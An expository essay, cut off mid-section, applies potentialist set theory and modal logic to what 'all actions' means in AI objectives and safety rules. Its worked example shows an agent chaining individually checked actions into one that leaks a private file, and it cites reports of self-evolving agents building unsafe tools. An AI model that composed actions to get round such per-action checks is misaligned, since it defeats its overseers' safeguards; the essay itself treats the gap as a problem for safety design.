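# Potentialist and modal readings of "all actions" in AI objectives

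## What "all actions" leaves unsaid in an objective or a safety rule

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of an objective. When such an objective or a safety rule refers to "all actions", a modal reading takes the phrase to cover every action the agent has now and every action it could come to have. The idea comes from the philosophy of set theory, the branch of mathematics that studies collections. Some philosophers hold that the sets are never complete, because any sets there are can be the members of a further set. Linnebo (2026), in *Strict potentialism in modal mirrors*, defines this view, potentialism, as the claim that objects of a certain kind arise successively in a process that has no completion. Actualists reply that all the sets do exist together, but are too many, or otherwise unfit, to form a set.

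Similarly, an agent that can combine its tools, or write and run programs, may gain actions that nobody could have listed when its designers wrote its objective and safety rules. The usual formal objectives are nevertheless defined over a fixed list of actions.

### Where the phrase comes in

Much of the theory of how an agent should act starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of a decision maker who acts step after step in a world that is partly a matter of chance. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a standard definition with five parts:

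- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- A, the set of the agent's possible actions;
- P, the transition probabilities, where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- R, the reward, a number that the agent receives for each step;
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

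"All actions" enters through the word "best". Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of the field, gives the equation that the value of a state must satisfy if the agent always chooses well:

V(s) = maxₐ ( R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) )

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, so the bracketed quantity, which we call Q(s, a), is the immediate reward of action a plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The "max" is the largest Q, and an action a is best in state s when Q(s, a) is at least as great as Q(s, b) for every action b in A.

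What counts as "all actions" also affects the value of each individual action, because V appears on the right-hand side too. The value of an action today depends on the agent choosing the best of all actions tomorrow. Suppose a world has a single state, a discount factor of 0.9, and two actions with rewards of 1 and 2. Always taking the better action is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Taking the worse one once, and the better one from then on, is worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. If the agent gains a third action with a reward of 3, the value of the state rises to 30, and the value of the worst action rises from 19 to 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, although its reward and effects have not changed.

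Guarantees about algorithms also depend on a closed list of actions. Policy iteration, a common method for finding the best policy, repeatedly improves a policy until no improvement remains. Murphy explains that it must stop because there are only finitely many deterministic policies, at most the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states, that limit is 59,049 policies for three actions and about 62 billion for twelve. If the list of actions is open, the argument gives no limit.

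Safety rules refer to "all actions" through the word "no", as in "no action may do harm". *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several forms of such rules. It distinguishes a safe set, which the agent must not leave, from a cost function with a threshold, and hard constraints, which bind at every step, from constraints that only bound the expected total cost. It also notes that such rules assume the constraints remain valid after deployment, even though a specification may be incomplete at design time. *SafeMind* (2025), which covers embodied agents that run on large language models, treats each rule as a yes-or-no test on a sequence of actions. Some tests require a condition to hold at every step, and others require one action to come before another, such as releasing the pressure in a cooker before opening it. These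 tests quantify over steps, but the agent's actions determine which sequences there are to test.

A rule about states alone, such as "the contents of the private file never leave the machine", avoids the problem only when we check each run as it happens. To show beforehand that the agent will keep the rule, we have to show that no action leads from a permitted state to a forbidden one, which is again a claim about all actions.

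### Domains, and an agent that outgrows one

Logicians call words such as "all", "some" and "no" quantifiers. They write ∀x for "every x is such that" and ∃x for "there is an x such that", so "no action leaks" becomes "∀x: x does not leak". Such a sentence has no truth value until someone supplies a domain, the collection over which x ranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers and Quantification* (2014) sets out the standard account, in which a "∀x" sentence is true when what follows "∀x" holds for every member of the domain. For example, "every number is greater than some other number" is true of the whole numbers if negative ones count, and false if the domain begins at zero. Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker can ever talk about absolutely everything, and Florio's *Unrestricted Quantification* surveys the debate. The question does not come up in an MDP, because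 the designer has written down the domain of actions as the set A.

A hypothetical agent shows what can go wrong. It has three basic actions: read a private file (r), write a line in a local log that it can neither read back nor send (w), and send a message containing whatever is in its working memory (s). The working memory empties after each action, so if the agent reads the file and then sends a message as a separate action, the message contains nothing private. A designer checks r, w and s one by one and correctly concludes that no action leaks.

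At each new stage of its development, the agent keeps the actions it had and can also chain any two of them into one. Its memory empties only at the end of the chain. An action is now a string of letters, and it leaks if it contains an r somewhere before an s. The simplest leak is rs, which reads the file and sends what it has read. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a sequence of individually permitted actions can produce an unacceptable state.

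There are 3ⁿ strings of length n. A string is leak-free if no s comes after its first r. If it contains no r, each letter is w or s, which gives 2ⁿ strings. If its first r is in a given position, each earlier letter is w or s and each later letter is r or w, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ strings for each of the n positions. So 2ⁿ + n·2ⁿ⁻¹ strings are leak-free, and the rest leak.

| Length of the string | Strings | Free of leaks | Leaks | First stage that has them |
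|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 81 | 48 | 33 | 2 |

Stage 0 has 3 actions, none of which leaks. Stage 1 has all strings of up to 2 letters, which makes 12 actions, 1 of which leaks. Stage 2 has all strings of up to 4 letters, which makes 120 actions, 41 of which leak. (Chaining pairs of stage 1 actions gives 144 combinations, but many produce the same string as another combination and count as the same action.) Stage 3 has all strings of up to 8 letters, which makes 9,840 actions, 7,537 of which leak.

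"No action leaks" was true when the designer wrote it and is false one stage later, even though the three actions were checked correctly and none of them has changed. If the designer had relied on that check and left outgoing messages unfiltered, the protection would have lasted only until the first chain.

### Stages, box and diamond

The sentence about leaks needs a vocabulary that tracks the growth. Hamkins and Linnebo (2017) supply one in *The modal logic of set-theoretic potentialism and the potentialist maximality principles*. They work with a collection of "worlds", each with its own domain, and a relation that holds when one world can lead to another. For an agent, a world is naturally called a stage, meaning a point in its development together with the actions that exist for it at that point. In the example, stage 1 is the point at which the agent has its twelve actions. A stage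 is accessible from another if further development can lead there, so stage 2 is accessible from stage 0 but not the other way round.

Hamkins and Linnebo require that every stage be accessible from itself, that any stage reachable in several steps count as accessible, and that nothing ever drop out of the domain. The last requirement is an idealization for agents, because their operators can withdraw a tool or a permission. The invented example meets it by construction.

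Two operators then speak about accessible stages:

- □ (box) means "at every accessible stage". At stage 0, "□: the agent can read the private file" is true, because no later stage loses r.
- ◇ (diamond) means "at some accessible stage". At stage 0, "◇: the agent has more than a hundred actions" is true, because stage 2 has 120.

Elsewhere in logic the same symbols mean "necessarily" and "possibly", and logics with such operators are called modal. Here they have only the meaning just given. In this sense, something possible at one stage can be impossible at a later one. For example, "◇: the agent has exactly three actions" is true at stage 0, which is accessible from itself, and false from stage 1 on.

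A ∀ or ∃ with no modal operator in front of it ranges only over what exists at the stage in question, so the designer's sentence could change truth value while its wording stayed the same. Potentialists put a box in front of ∀ and a diamond in front of ∃ to speak about all sets, including those still to come.

### Concepts that outrun any list

The philosopher Michael Dummett called a concept indefinitely extensible if, roughly, any definite totality of things that fall under it lets us describe another thing that falls under it but lies outside the totality. Uzquiano (2015), in *Varieties of Indefinite Extensibility*, illustrates this with sets. Given any definite totality of sets, we can form the set of exactly those among them that are not members of themselves. If this new set belonged to the original totality, it would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. That is a contradiction,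 so the new set lies outside the totality, and the same step applies to the larger totality that includes it. Uzquiano points out that denying that the new set can be formed, without an independent reason, only forbids the step and does not explain why it fails. On the modal version of the idea, the sets at one stage can form a further set at a later stage, and there is no last stage.

The invented agent's actions behave like this up to a point. Chaining the longest action on any finite list with itself gives an action too long to be on the list. But the finite strings of r, w and s form an ordinary infinite set, and chaining two of its members always gives another member. Whether the agent therefore has a definite totality of possible actions depends on one's view of the infinite. Linnebo contrasts Aristotle, for whom no infinite collection is ever complete, with Cantor, the founder of set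 theory, for whom every set is complete and only the collection of all sets is not. A follower of Cantor would say that the agent does have such a totality. The harder case is an agent that can also acquire new basic actions, or new ways of combining old ones, that nobody had in mind when the basic actions were listed as r, w and s.

### Three readings and what divides them

A rule about "all actions" could mean at least three things. On the fixed-domain reading, it covers every member of a single totality that the designer specifies in advance. On the stage-by-stage reading, it covers all actions at the present stage, and someone checks the rule again whenever the agent gains actions. On the modal reading, it covers all actions at every accessible stage.

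At stage 0, "no action leaks" is true on the stage-by-stage reading but false on the modal reading, because the leaking action rs becomes available at stage 1. On the fixed-domain reading, the sentence is true if the totality is the three basic actions and false if it is all finite strings. A well-chosen totality can therefore give the same truth value as the modal reading, so this example alone does not show that we need modal operators.

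The choice seems to depend on harder questions. Do the agent's present means of making actions determine which actions can ever exist, so that a designer could specify the totality after all? If the agent could develop in two different directions, do both lead to a common later stage? Does an action that is harmless at one stage stay harmless at later ones? Is there a best action if every stage may bring a better one? Can anyone prove a claim about actions that do not exist yet, or only retest it at each stage?

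Existing work on incomplete knowledge addresses a somewhat different question. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) drop the traditional MDP assumption that the decision maker knows all states and actions. Their decision maker starts with some of the actions and has a special "explore" action that may reveal more. They also describe a wider space of potential actions, such as every possible input from every device attached to a video game, but they leave it out of the formal model because it may change as the player becomes more sophisticated. The model has a fixed set A, which the decision maker gradually discovers. Their definition of near-optimal play relies on the difference between an action that exists but is unknown and one that does not exist yet, since it measures the player against the underlying MDP with its full set of actions.

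Little or no literature combines potentialist set theory with the objectives of AI agents. The nearest work uses modal notions for other purposes. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines "modal tasks", in which the reward depends on the transition probabilities as well as the state and action. The reward therefore depends on what could happen as well as what does. The paper shows that, apart from trivial cases, no ordinary reward function expresses such a task in all environments. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) applies modal logic to the European Union's AI law, with operators for obligation and for an agent's seeing to it that something is the case. Neither paper has a domain of actions that grows. Hamkins and Linnebo remark that a potentialist account is possible for essentially any kind of structure, which makes actions a legitimate candidate. Their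 theorems apply only if an agent's development meets the conditions they set, which has to be argued separately for each kind of agent.

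## How potentialist set theory makes quantifiers modal

Modal quantifiers came into set theory as a response to a contradiction. Early set theorists assumed that for every condition, there is a set of all the things that meet it. In 1901 Bertrand Russell showed that the condition "is not a member of itself" then gives a set that is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Today's standard theory, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), avoids the contradiction by assuming less. In ZFC, a condition determines a subset of any set we already have, but it need not determine a set by itself. The axioms also imply that there is no set of all sets.

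Potentialists accept that proof but do not think it explains enough. In *Why be a Height Potentialist?*, Soysal argues against potentialism and collects the complaints of its defenders. One of them, James Studd, asks what about the world lets some sets form a set and prevents others from doing so.

### From Cantor's letters to a modal theory

Cantor had outlined an answer before Russell found his paradox. He thought of a set as many things gathered into one, and in an 1897 letter to David Hilbert, which Linnebo quotes, he said that this gathering is possible only if the things can exist together. Two years later, in a letter to Richard Dedekind, he distinguished two sorts of "multiplicity". In a consistent multiplicity, all the elements can be together without contradiction, so they can form a set. In an inconsistent one, such as the multiplicity of all sets, assuming that the elements are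 all together leads to a contradiction. Cantor used words such as "possible" freely in these letters, but he did not build a theory on them.

Later philosophers used modality to interpret mathematics in two ways. Hilary Putnam proposed in 1967 that mathematics is about which structures are possible, and Geoffrey Hellman developed the idea in 1989. Charles Parsons used modal operators in 1977 to interpret Cantor. On his reading, each element of Russell's would-be set can exist, but they cannot all exist together. Berry's *A Logical Foundation for Potentialist Set Theory* (2022) contrasts these traditions and places Linnebo and Studd in Parsons's. For Putnam and Hellman, any objects can serve as sets if there are enough of them in the right arrangement. Parsons and his successors are concerned with the sets themselves, and hold that a set's members determine its identity.

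Linnebo and Studd both published full systems in 2013. *The potential hierarchy of sets* (Linnebo 2013) develops a modal set theory that is equi-interpretable with Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, meaning that each theory can be translated into the other so that theorems remain theorems. A stage is now a point in the generation of sets, together with the sets that exist at that point. Studd's system has operators that look back to earlier stages as well as forward to later ones. *Why are all the sets all the sets?* (Button 2024) describes a simplified descendant of Studd's system, in which some things form a set exactly when each of them existed at an earlier stage. The system set out below is Linnebo's, which needs only the forward-looking box and diamond.

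### Any things can form a set

An ordinary variable x stands for one thing. To express Cantor's idea about many things that exist together, potentialists borrow plural variables from plural logic, the logic of expressions such as "these books". The variable xx stands for some things, and u ≺ xx means that u is one of them. Logicians call xx a "plurality" for convenience, but they don't mean an extra object in addition to those things. They often allow an empty plurality because it simplifies the rules. Set(xx, y) means that y is the set whose elements are exactly xx.

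Potentialism about sets then comes down to two claims:

- □∀xx ◇∃y Set(xx, y). At every accessible stage, whatever things exist there, a set of them can be formed.
- ¬◇∀xx ∃y Set(xx, y). At no accessible stage do all the pluralities already have their sets.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose we start with no sets, and each stage adds every set whose members exist at the stage before. Stage 0 has only the empty plurality, so stage 1 has one set, the empty set ∅. Stage 2 has two sets, ∅ and {∅}. From these we can select four pluralities: nothing, ∅ alone, {∅} alone, and both. The first two already form sets, ∅ and {∅}. Stage 3 adds the sets of the other two, {{∅}} and {∅, {∅}}, and so has four sets. Stage 4 has 16 and stage 5 has 65,536. A stage with n sets has 2ⁿ pluralities, which is always more than n, so some plurality does not yet form a set. Cantor proved that the same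 holds when n is infinite.

The two claims about sets have the same form as an older pair about numbers. Linnebo and Shapiro's *Actual and Potential Infinity* (2019) expresses Aristotle's view of the natural numbers as □∀m ◇∃n Succ(m, n) together with ¬◇∀m ∃n Succ(m, n), where Succ(m, n) means that n is the next number after m. We can always generate a next number, but no stage can contain a next number for every number in it. A follower of Cantor rejects the second formula about numbers but accepts both claims about sets.

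### Where Russell's argument breaks

If any things can form a set, it may seem that Russell's paradox must return. In 2017 a contributor to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics argued that it does, and that Linnebo's theory is inconsistent. The argument starts from plural comprehension, the principle that for any condition there are some things that are exactly the things meeting it. It has three steps:

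1. By plural comprehension, there are some things rr such that ∀x (x ≺ rr ↔ x ∉ x).
2. Since any things can form a set, ◇∃y □∀u (u ∈ y ↔ u ≺ rr).
3. Therefore ◇∃y □∀u (u ∈ y ↔ u ∉ u).

Line 3 is contradictory, as we can see by taking u to be y itself. But Menzel (2017), in *Is Linnebo's system MS inconsistent?*, replied that line 3 does not follow. Line 1 is true of the sets at the stage where we picked out rr, but to get line 3 we would need line 1 to hold at all later stages too. It does not, because pluralities are rigid. At every later stage, rr are still exactly the same things, while new sets that are not members of themselves keep appearing.

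At stage 2 of the example, neither ∅ nor {∅} is a member of itself, so rr are these two sets. The set of them, {∅, {∅}}, first exists at stage 3. It is neither a member of itself nor one of rr. This is all line 2 requires, so there is no contradiction.

Russell's reasoning still proves the potentialist's second claim, that no stage has sets for all of its pluralities. If the things rr had a set at their own stage, line 1 would apply to that set and the contradiction would return. Menzel points out that Linnebo proved the modal theory to be interpretable in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, so any contradiction elsewhere in it would also give a contradiction in ordinary set theory.

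### Translating ordinary mathematics

Mathematicians write "every set is a member of some set" as ∀x ∃y x ∈ y, without boxes or diamonds. At stage 2 of the example, this sentence is false if the quantifiers range only over what exists there, because {∅} is not yet a member of anything. A potentialist who wants to keep the theorem has to say that its quantifiers were always meant to range beyond a single stage.

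The potentialist translation makes this explicit by replacing every ∀ with □∀ and every ∃ with ◇∃, while leaving "and", "or", "not" and "if" unchanged. The sentence becomes □∀x ◇∃y x ∈ y, which means that whatever set there may come to be, there could come to be a set that contains it. This is true at stage 2 and at every other stage. Linnebo and Shapiro call the combinations □∀ and ◇∃ modalized quantifiers. We write φ◇ for the translation of a formula φ.

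Potentialists translate ∃ as ◇∃, whereas an older translation, due to Kurt Gödel, replaces ∀ with □∀ but leaves ∃ as it is. Gödel wanted to relate modal logic to intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Linnebo and Shapiro explain why his translation does not suit potentialists. It turns "every number has a successor" into □∀m ∃n Succ(m, n). If this holds at a stage that contains a number, that stage must also contain every greater number, but Aristotle denied that infinitely many numbers could exist at once.

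### The logic of box and diamond

The rules for the operators depend on which stages are accessible from which others. The potentialist uses a system called S4.2, and each of its characteristic axioms corresponds to an assumption about accessibility.

| Assumption about accessibility | Axiom |
|---|---|
| Every stage is accessible from itself (reflexivity) | □p → p |
| A stage that we can reach in several steps is accessible (transitivity) | □p → □□p |
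| Any two developments from one stage can meet at a later stage (convergence) | ◇□p → □◇p |

The first two axioms give the system S4, and the assumptions behind them were already part of the notion of accessibility.

Convergence needs an argument. At stage 2 of the example, two pluralities lack sets. Suppose we can form one set at a time, instead of a whole level at once. We may then start with either {{∅}} or {∅, {∅}}. Whichever we choose, the materials for the other remain, so we can form it next and end up with the same sets. Linnebo and Shapiro make the same point about geometry: a person who can bisect either of two line segments can still bisect the second after bisecting the first. In their terms, a licence to generate an object is never revoked.

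The convergence axiom, ◇□p → □◇p, can be proved as follows. Suppose ◇□p is true at a stage S. Then p holds permanently from some stage A accessible from S. Let B be any stage accessible from S. By convergence, some stage C is accessible from both A and B. Since C is accessible from A, p is true at C, and so ◇p is true at B. Since B was arbitrary, □◇p is true at S.

The axiom must begin with ◇□p rather than ◇p. The stronger principle ◇p → □◇p, which holds in many other modal logics, fails here because a statement such as "there are exactly two sets" may be possible at first but becomes impossible once there are more than two. Only when p can become permanently true does the axiom guarantee that p will remain possible.

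The valid modal principles depend on how the universe of sets grows. If it grows one whole level at a time, as in the original example, the stages form a single line, and Hamkins and Linnebo prove that the valid principles are exactly those of S4.3, a stronger system than S4.2. If it grows by forcing, a technique that can add new subsets of existing sets, they find that the valid principles are exactly those of S4.2. If it can grow in different ways that no later stage can reconcile, the valid principles may be only those of S4.

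### The mirroring theorem

The translation would be of little use if it changed which arguments are valid. Mathematicians would have to learn a new logic for reasoning about sets. The mirroring theorem, which Linnebo proved in 2013, shows that they do not have to, provided that two conditions hold. One is convergence. The other is that atomic statements, the simplest ones in the language, are stable. A statement is stable if, once true of certain objects, it stays true of them at all later stages, and once false, it stays false:

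φ → □φ and ¬φ → □¬φ

In set theory, the atomic statements have the form x ∈ y or x = y. An existing set does not gain or lose members when further sets appear, so these statements are stable.

Under the two conditions, the theorem says that for any non-modal formulas φ₁, …, φₙ and ψ,

φ₁, …, φₙ ⊢ ψ if and only if φ₁◇, …, φₙ◇ ⊢◇ ψ◇

Here ⊢ means that the conclusion has a proof from the premises in classical first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some" applied to individual objects, without plural variables. The symbol ⊢◇ means that it has a proof in the same logic with S4.2 and the stability axioms added. A potentialist can therefore delete the modal operators, reason in the usual way, and put them back into the conclusion.

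The main step towards the theorem is a lemma that all translated formulas are stable, not just atomic ones. Consider ◇∃x φ◇(x), and assume that φ◇ is stable. If the formula is true at a stage, some accessible stage A contains an object a with φ◇(a). Let B be any other accessible stage. By convergence, some stage C is accessible from both A and B. The object a still exists at C, and φ◇(a) is still true there, so ◇∃x φ◇(x) is true at B. If the formula is false at the original stage, no accessible stage contains a suitable object. Every stage accessible from B is also accessible from the original stage, so the formula is false at B too. The case of □∀ is similar. It follows, as Linnebo notes, that ◇φ, φ and □φ are equivalent for any translated formula φ. Such a formula therefore has the same truth value at every stage where the objects it mentions exist.

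Without convergence and stability, the translation can make valid inferences fail. Ordinary logic lets us infer "there are an F and a G" from "there is an F" and "there is a G". Suppose convergence fails because a process could produce an F or a G, but either choice would permanently rule out the other. The translated premises are both true, since an F is possible and a G is possible, but the translated conclusion, ◇∃x ◇∃y (Fx ∧ Gy), is false. Now suppose stability fails because an object a is F now but will stop being F as soon as the first G appears. Then "a is F" and "there could come to be a G" are both true, but "there could come to be a G while a is F" is false.

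### Truth in a limit structure

The mirroring theorem is about proofs. Hamkins and Linnebo have a companion result about truth, which shows more directly why modalized quantifiers behave as though they ranged over everything at once.

Hamkins and Linnebo call a structure M the limit of the stages if every stage is a part of M and the same atomic statements about the stage's objects are true in both. We must also be able to reach, from any stage, a stage that contains any given object of M. For example, if each stage consists of the numbers from 0 to some n, with their usual order, the limit is the structure of all the natural numbers.

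The theorem says that a non-modal formula ψ is true of some objects in M if and only if ψ◇ is true of them at any stage where they exist. The proof is an induction on the way ψ is built up from simpler formulas:

- If ψ is atomic, it contains no quantifiers, so ψ◇ is the same formula. The stage and M agree on it by assumption.
- If ψ is built from simpler formulas with "not", "and" or "or", and the theorem holds for those formulas, it holds for ψ.
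- If ψ is ∃x φ(x) and is true in M, then M contains an object b with φ(b). This b may not exist yet at the present stage, but we can reach a stage that contains it. The theorem already holds for the simpler formula φ, so φ◇(b) is true at that later stage, and ◇∃x φ◇(x) is true at the present one. Conversely, if ◇∃x φ◇(x) is true now, some later stage contains an object b with φ◇(b). Then φ(b) is true in M, and so is ∃x φ(x).
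- If ψ is ∀x φ(x), it means that there is no counterexample to φ, so the previous two cases cover it.

The translation differs from checking a sentence at each stage separately, as the example of the numbers shows. "There is a greatest number" is true at every stage, since n is the greatest number at the stage that ends with n. So □(∃x ∀y y ≤ x) is true. But the translation is ◇∃x □∀y y ≤ x, which requires a number that nothing generated later will exceed. This is false, as is the original sentence in the limit, where there is no greatest number. Putting a single box in front of the whole sentence is therefore not equivalent to the translation, which has to modalize each quantifier.

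Hamkins and Linnebo observe that the theorem lets a potentialist speak of truth in M without counting M among the things that exist. For sets, however, M would have to be the completed universe of all sets, and a potentialist who denies that there is such a universe cannot take a theorem about it quite literally. The mirroring theorem avoids this difficulty because it compares proofs and does not refer to a limit.

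### What the operators add

If translated sentences obey ordinary logic and have the truth values an actualist expects, one can ask what the modal operators add. Hamkins (2018) argues in *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm* that convergent forms of potentialism are implicitly actualist. When all developments converge, the stages determine one definite limit, and the potentialist appears to be talking about that limit indirectly. Cantor similarly thought that the potential infinite always presupposes an actual one.

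Some modal formulas are not translations of non-modal ones. One example is the claim that set formation cannot be completed, ¬◇∀xx ∃y Set(xx, y), in which the ∀ has no box and the ∃ has no diamond. If we delete the modal operators from the potentialist's two claims, they become ∀xx ∃y Set(xx, y) and its negation. The potentialist therefore needs the modal language to state the view without contradiction.

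An actualist may say that this difference is only philosophical. Linnebo and Shapiro therefore point to a difference in logic, which appears once plural variables are in play. Actualists accept plural comprehension for every condition, including "is a set": there are some things that are all the sets. The potentialist translation of that statement is

◇∃xx □∀u (u ≺ xx ↔ u is a set)

This is true only if, at some stage, there are some things xx that include every set that exists at any later stage. Because pluralities are rigid, xx never gain members, but new sets keep appearing, so the statement is false. For the potentialist, "all the sets" does not pick out any things, although □∀ still lets us generalize about every set there could be.

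Linnebo and Shapiro illustrate the difference between a plurality and a condition with web pages. No new page can link to exactly those pages that do not link to themselves, if the new page is counted too, because it would have to link to itself if and only if it did not. But given a list of all the existing pages that do not link to themselves, a designer can easily make a new page that links to everything on the list. Sets correspond to lists, which leave out any page made afterward, whereas a condition may apply to the new page.

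The same difference affects arithmetic. For an Aristotelian, every plurality of numbers is finite, because every stage is finite. Axioms that quantify over arbitrary pluralities of numbers are therefore much weaker than they are for an actualist. But this result depends on reading the higher-order variables as plurals. If they stand for properties instead, a property such as being a set can apply to more things at later stages, and Linnebo and Shapiro concede that the potentialist then has no reason to restrict comprehension. They also acknowledge that philosophers have questioned whether ordinary plural expressions are rigid, and say that they would stipulate rigidity if they had to. So their reply establishes a real logical difference between the views, but an actualist can avoid it by refusing to let the argument depend on plurals.

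### Potentialism without modal operators

Plural logic also makes it possible to state potentialism without modal operators. According to Linnebo (2026), potentialists who keep the box and diamond in the language can use traditional plural logic, which includes comprehension for every condition. If they "switch off" the operators, they have to give up some of that logic.

Linnebo calls the remaining system Basic Plural Logic. It guarantees an empty plurality, and it lets us add one thing to some things, combine two pluralities into one, and select from a plurality the things that meet a condition. It does not let a condition alone define a plurality, so we can't use it to form a plurality of all sets, because no stage contains them all to select from. Selection is safe because everything we select from already exists at one stage. Later stages add nothing to the original plurality, and translated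 conditions are stable, so the selection never needs revising.

The plural mirroring theorem extends the earlier result to plural logic. An argument is valid in Basic Plural Logic if and only if its potentialist translation is valid in the modal system with traditional plural logic. The proof also needs a translation from modal to non-modal language, which represents a stage by the plurality of things that exist there. "At every accessible stage" becomes "for any things that include these", and "at some accessible stage" becomes "for some things that include these". Convergence corresponds to the rule for combining pluralities, since two pluralities that extend a third are both included in their union. Linnebo adds that small changes make the two systems definitionally equivalent, so that a formula translated into the other system and back is equivalent to the original.

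In the non-modal version, the central claim about sets is that any things form a set, or ∀xx ∃y Set(xx, y). This would bring back Russell's paradox in traditional plural logic, but not in the restricted logic, which has no plurality of all the sets that are not members of themselves. Florio and Linnebo (2020) had already developed a somewhat stronger system of this restricted kind in *Critical plural logic*. If we add to their system that any things form a set, that sets with the same elements are identical, and that all sets arise in this way, we can prove every axiom of ZFC except the power set axiom, which says that each set has a set of all its subsets and needs a further assumption.

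All this applies to what Linnebo calls liberal potentialism. Strict potentialism, which holds that truths as well as objects come about in stages, leads to intuitionistic logic instead.

### What kind of possibility?

The theorems use only the structural features of the stages, namely growing domains, convergence and stability, so they hold whatever "can" means in "any things can form a set". Linnebo and Shapiro deliberately leave the meaning of "can" open, but a philosopher who claims that potentialism is true, or that it explains the paradoxes, has to say more about what it means.

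The most familiar candidate is metaphysical possibility, which concerns how the world could have been. It suits Aristotle's example of a stick that one could always divide again much better than it suits pure sets, which are built up from the empty set alone. Most philosophers think that pure sets exist necessarily if they exist at all, so none could be possible without already existing. Putnam and Hellman instead rely on a logical or mathematical kind of possibility, and Berry also takes logical possibility as basic. The reviewer of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees that we understood logical possibility before anyone defined it in terms of sets, but doubts that we can leave it unexplained. Parsons treated the possibility of sets as its own kind of possibility.

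Studd takes another approach, based on Kit Fine's distinction between what would be true if circumstances were different and what would be true if we interpreted our words differently. Studd uses the second, "interpretational" understanding, on which ◇φ means roughly that we could reinterpret our language, within certain limits, so that φ. Button reports a similar gloss by Linnebo, on which we introduce new objects by abstraction and so shift the meaning of the language. On both accounts, the range of things that "set" and "everything" cover grows, but no new sets come into existence.

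Soysal argues that none of these accounts gives potentialists the explanatory advantage they claim. An actualist can explain why there is no set of all sets. Such a set would have to be a member of itself, and the axioms imply that no set is. Potentialists say that the sets that actually exist could form a set, so they must explain why that set does not actually exist. If the possibility is a primitive notion, saying that the set is merely possible explains little. If people bring sets into existence, that explains the set's absence, but few philosophers would accept this, and most potentialists do not. If the possibility is interpretational, potentialists can answer that we have not yet extended the word "set" that far. The actualist can agree that we could extend it, and suggest calling the additional things "shmets" to avoid confusion. Soysal concludes that the dispute is verbal, that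 only practical considerations can settle it, and that these favour actualism.

Button argues that if it is contingent which sets actually exist, something must explain it, and for pure sets the only plausible explanation is what we do, such as how we use mathematical language. Every possible height of the hierarchy would then require a different possible way for a community to behave. But standard models of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory have "inaccessibly" many levels, far more than there are real numbers, and it is hard to believe that communities could behave in so many different ways. This seems to me a strong objection to interpretational potentialism, but actualism still has its own difficulty. Button writes that someone who holds that sets exist necessarily also cannot explain why these are all the sets there are.

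Potentialists can avoid both criticisms by denying that some sets are actual and others merely possible. Button mostly does not read Linnebo as an interpretationalist. He takes Linnebo to hold that all pure sets exist necessarily, that the members of a set are prior to the set, and that there are no things that are all the sets. The diamond then describes an order of dependence among sets, not something that might have happened. The non-modal version supports this reply because it needs no expression for "actual set". But the reply then depends entirely on restricting plural comprehension, which actualists see no reason to do. Button also argues that priority is irrelevant, because even if members are prior to their sets, that does not explain why some things would fail to form a set.

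## The modal reading: every action at every stage that can be reached

Philosophers disagree about what makes a set possible, but it is usually clear what makes a new action possible for an agent. Someone installs a tool, or the agent writes a program or chains two actions it already has. This makes the potentialist translation easy to try on rules about actions. The restated rules below are new applications of Linnebo's and Hamkins's definitions, which neither of them applied to such rules.

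Let Safe(a) mean that running action a would not leak the private file. The designer's rule "no action leaks" is then ∀a Safe(a). On the modal reading, it becomes □∀a Safe(a), which means that at every accessible stage, every action that exists there is safe.

### Binding actions that nobody has thought of

A designer who forbids leaks wants the file to stay private, regardless of which actions existed when the designer wrote the rule. If the agent later builds a tool that posts the file on a website, the fact that the tool is new would not excuse the leak.

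Many current agents gain actions after deployment. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that update their own tool definitions and skill libraries from experience, and concludes that this adaptation can itself make them more or less safe. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers agents that create, select, refine and reuse tools. One example is Voyager, which plays Minecraft by writing its own skills in JavaScript. The paper warns that tools that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. In the experiments in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), even agents built on leading models of the time often created tools with vulnerabilities and later reused them.

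*AutoSpec* (2026) starts with the rules that experts write for such agents before deployment. These rules catch known hazards, such as a command that deletes every file on a machine, but well-tested agents still fail in new ways. *AutoSpec* therefore revises the rules using people's judgments of whether individual actions are safe. Revising a rule this way makes sense only if the reviewers want something the old rule captured incompletely. The formula □∀a Safe(a) expresses what they want, and the current list of blocked commands is an attempt to enforce it.

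The modal rule also does without a finished list of actions. In □∀a, the ∀ ranges over the actions of one stage at a time, and no stage has to contain them all. The designer has to supply a test of safety that applies to any action, however it came about, and an account of which developments count. A critic may reply that this only moves the problem, because the box now ranges over a finished list of stages. This is true of the usual semantics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *The Possibilism-Actualism Debate* describes the box as literally a quantifier over possible worlds. Potentialists can answer that reasoning with the box requires only axioms such as □p → □□p, not a list of stages. That is a good answer for proofs, but anyone who works out truth values stage by stage, as in the example of r, w and s, relies on a description of the stages.

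### Four ways to write the rule

An action can exist without being available, for instance when an operator has withdrawn permission to use it. Let Available(a) mean that the agent can execute a at the stage in question. A withdrawn tool then becomes unavailable but stays in the domain. The domain therefore never shrinks, so withdrawn tools no longer conflict with the conditions that Hamkins and Linnebo set.

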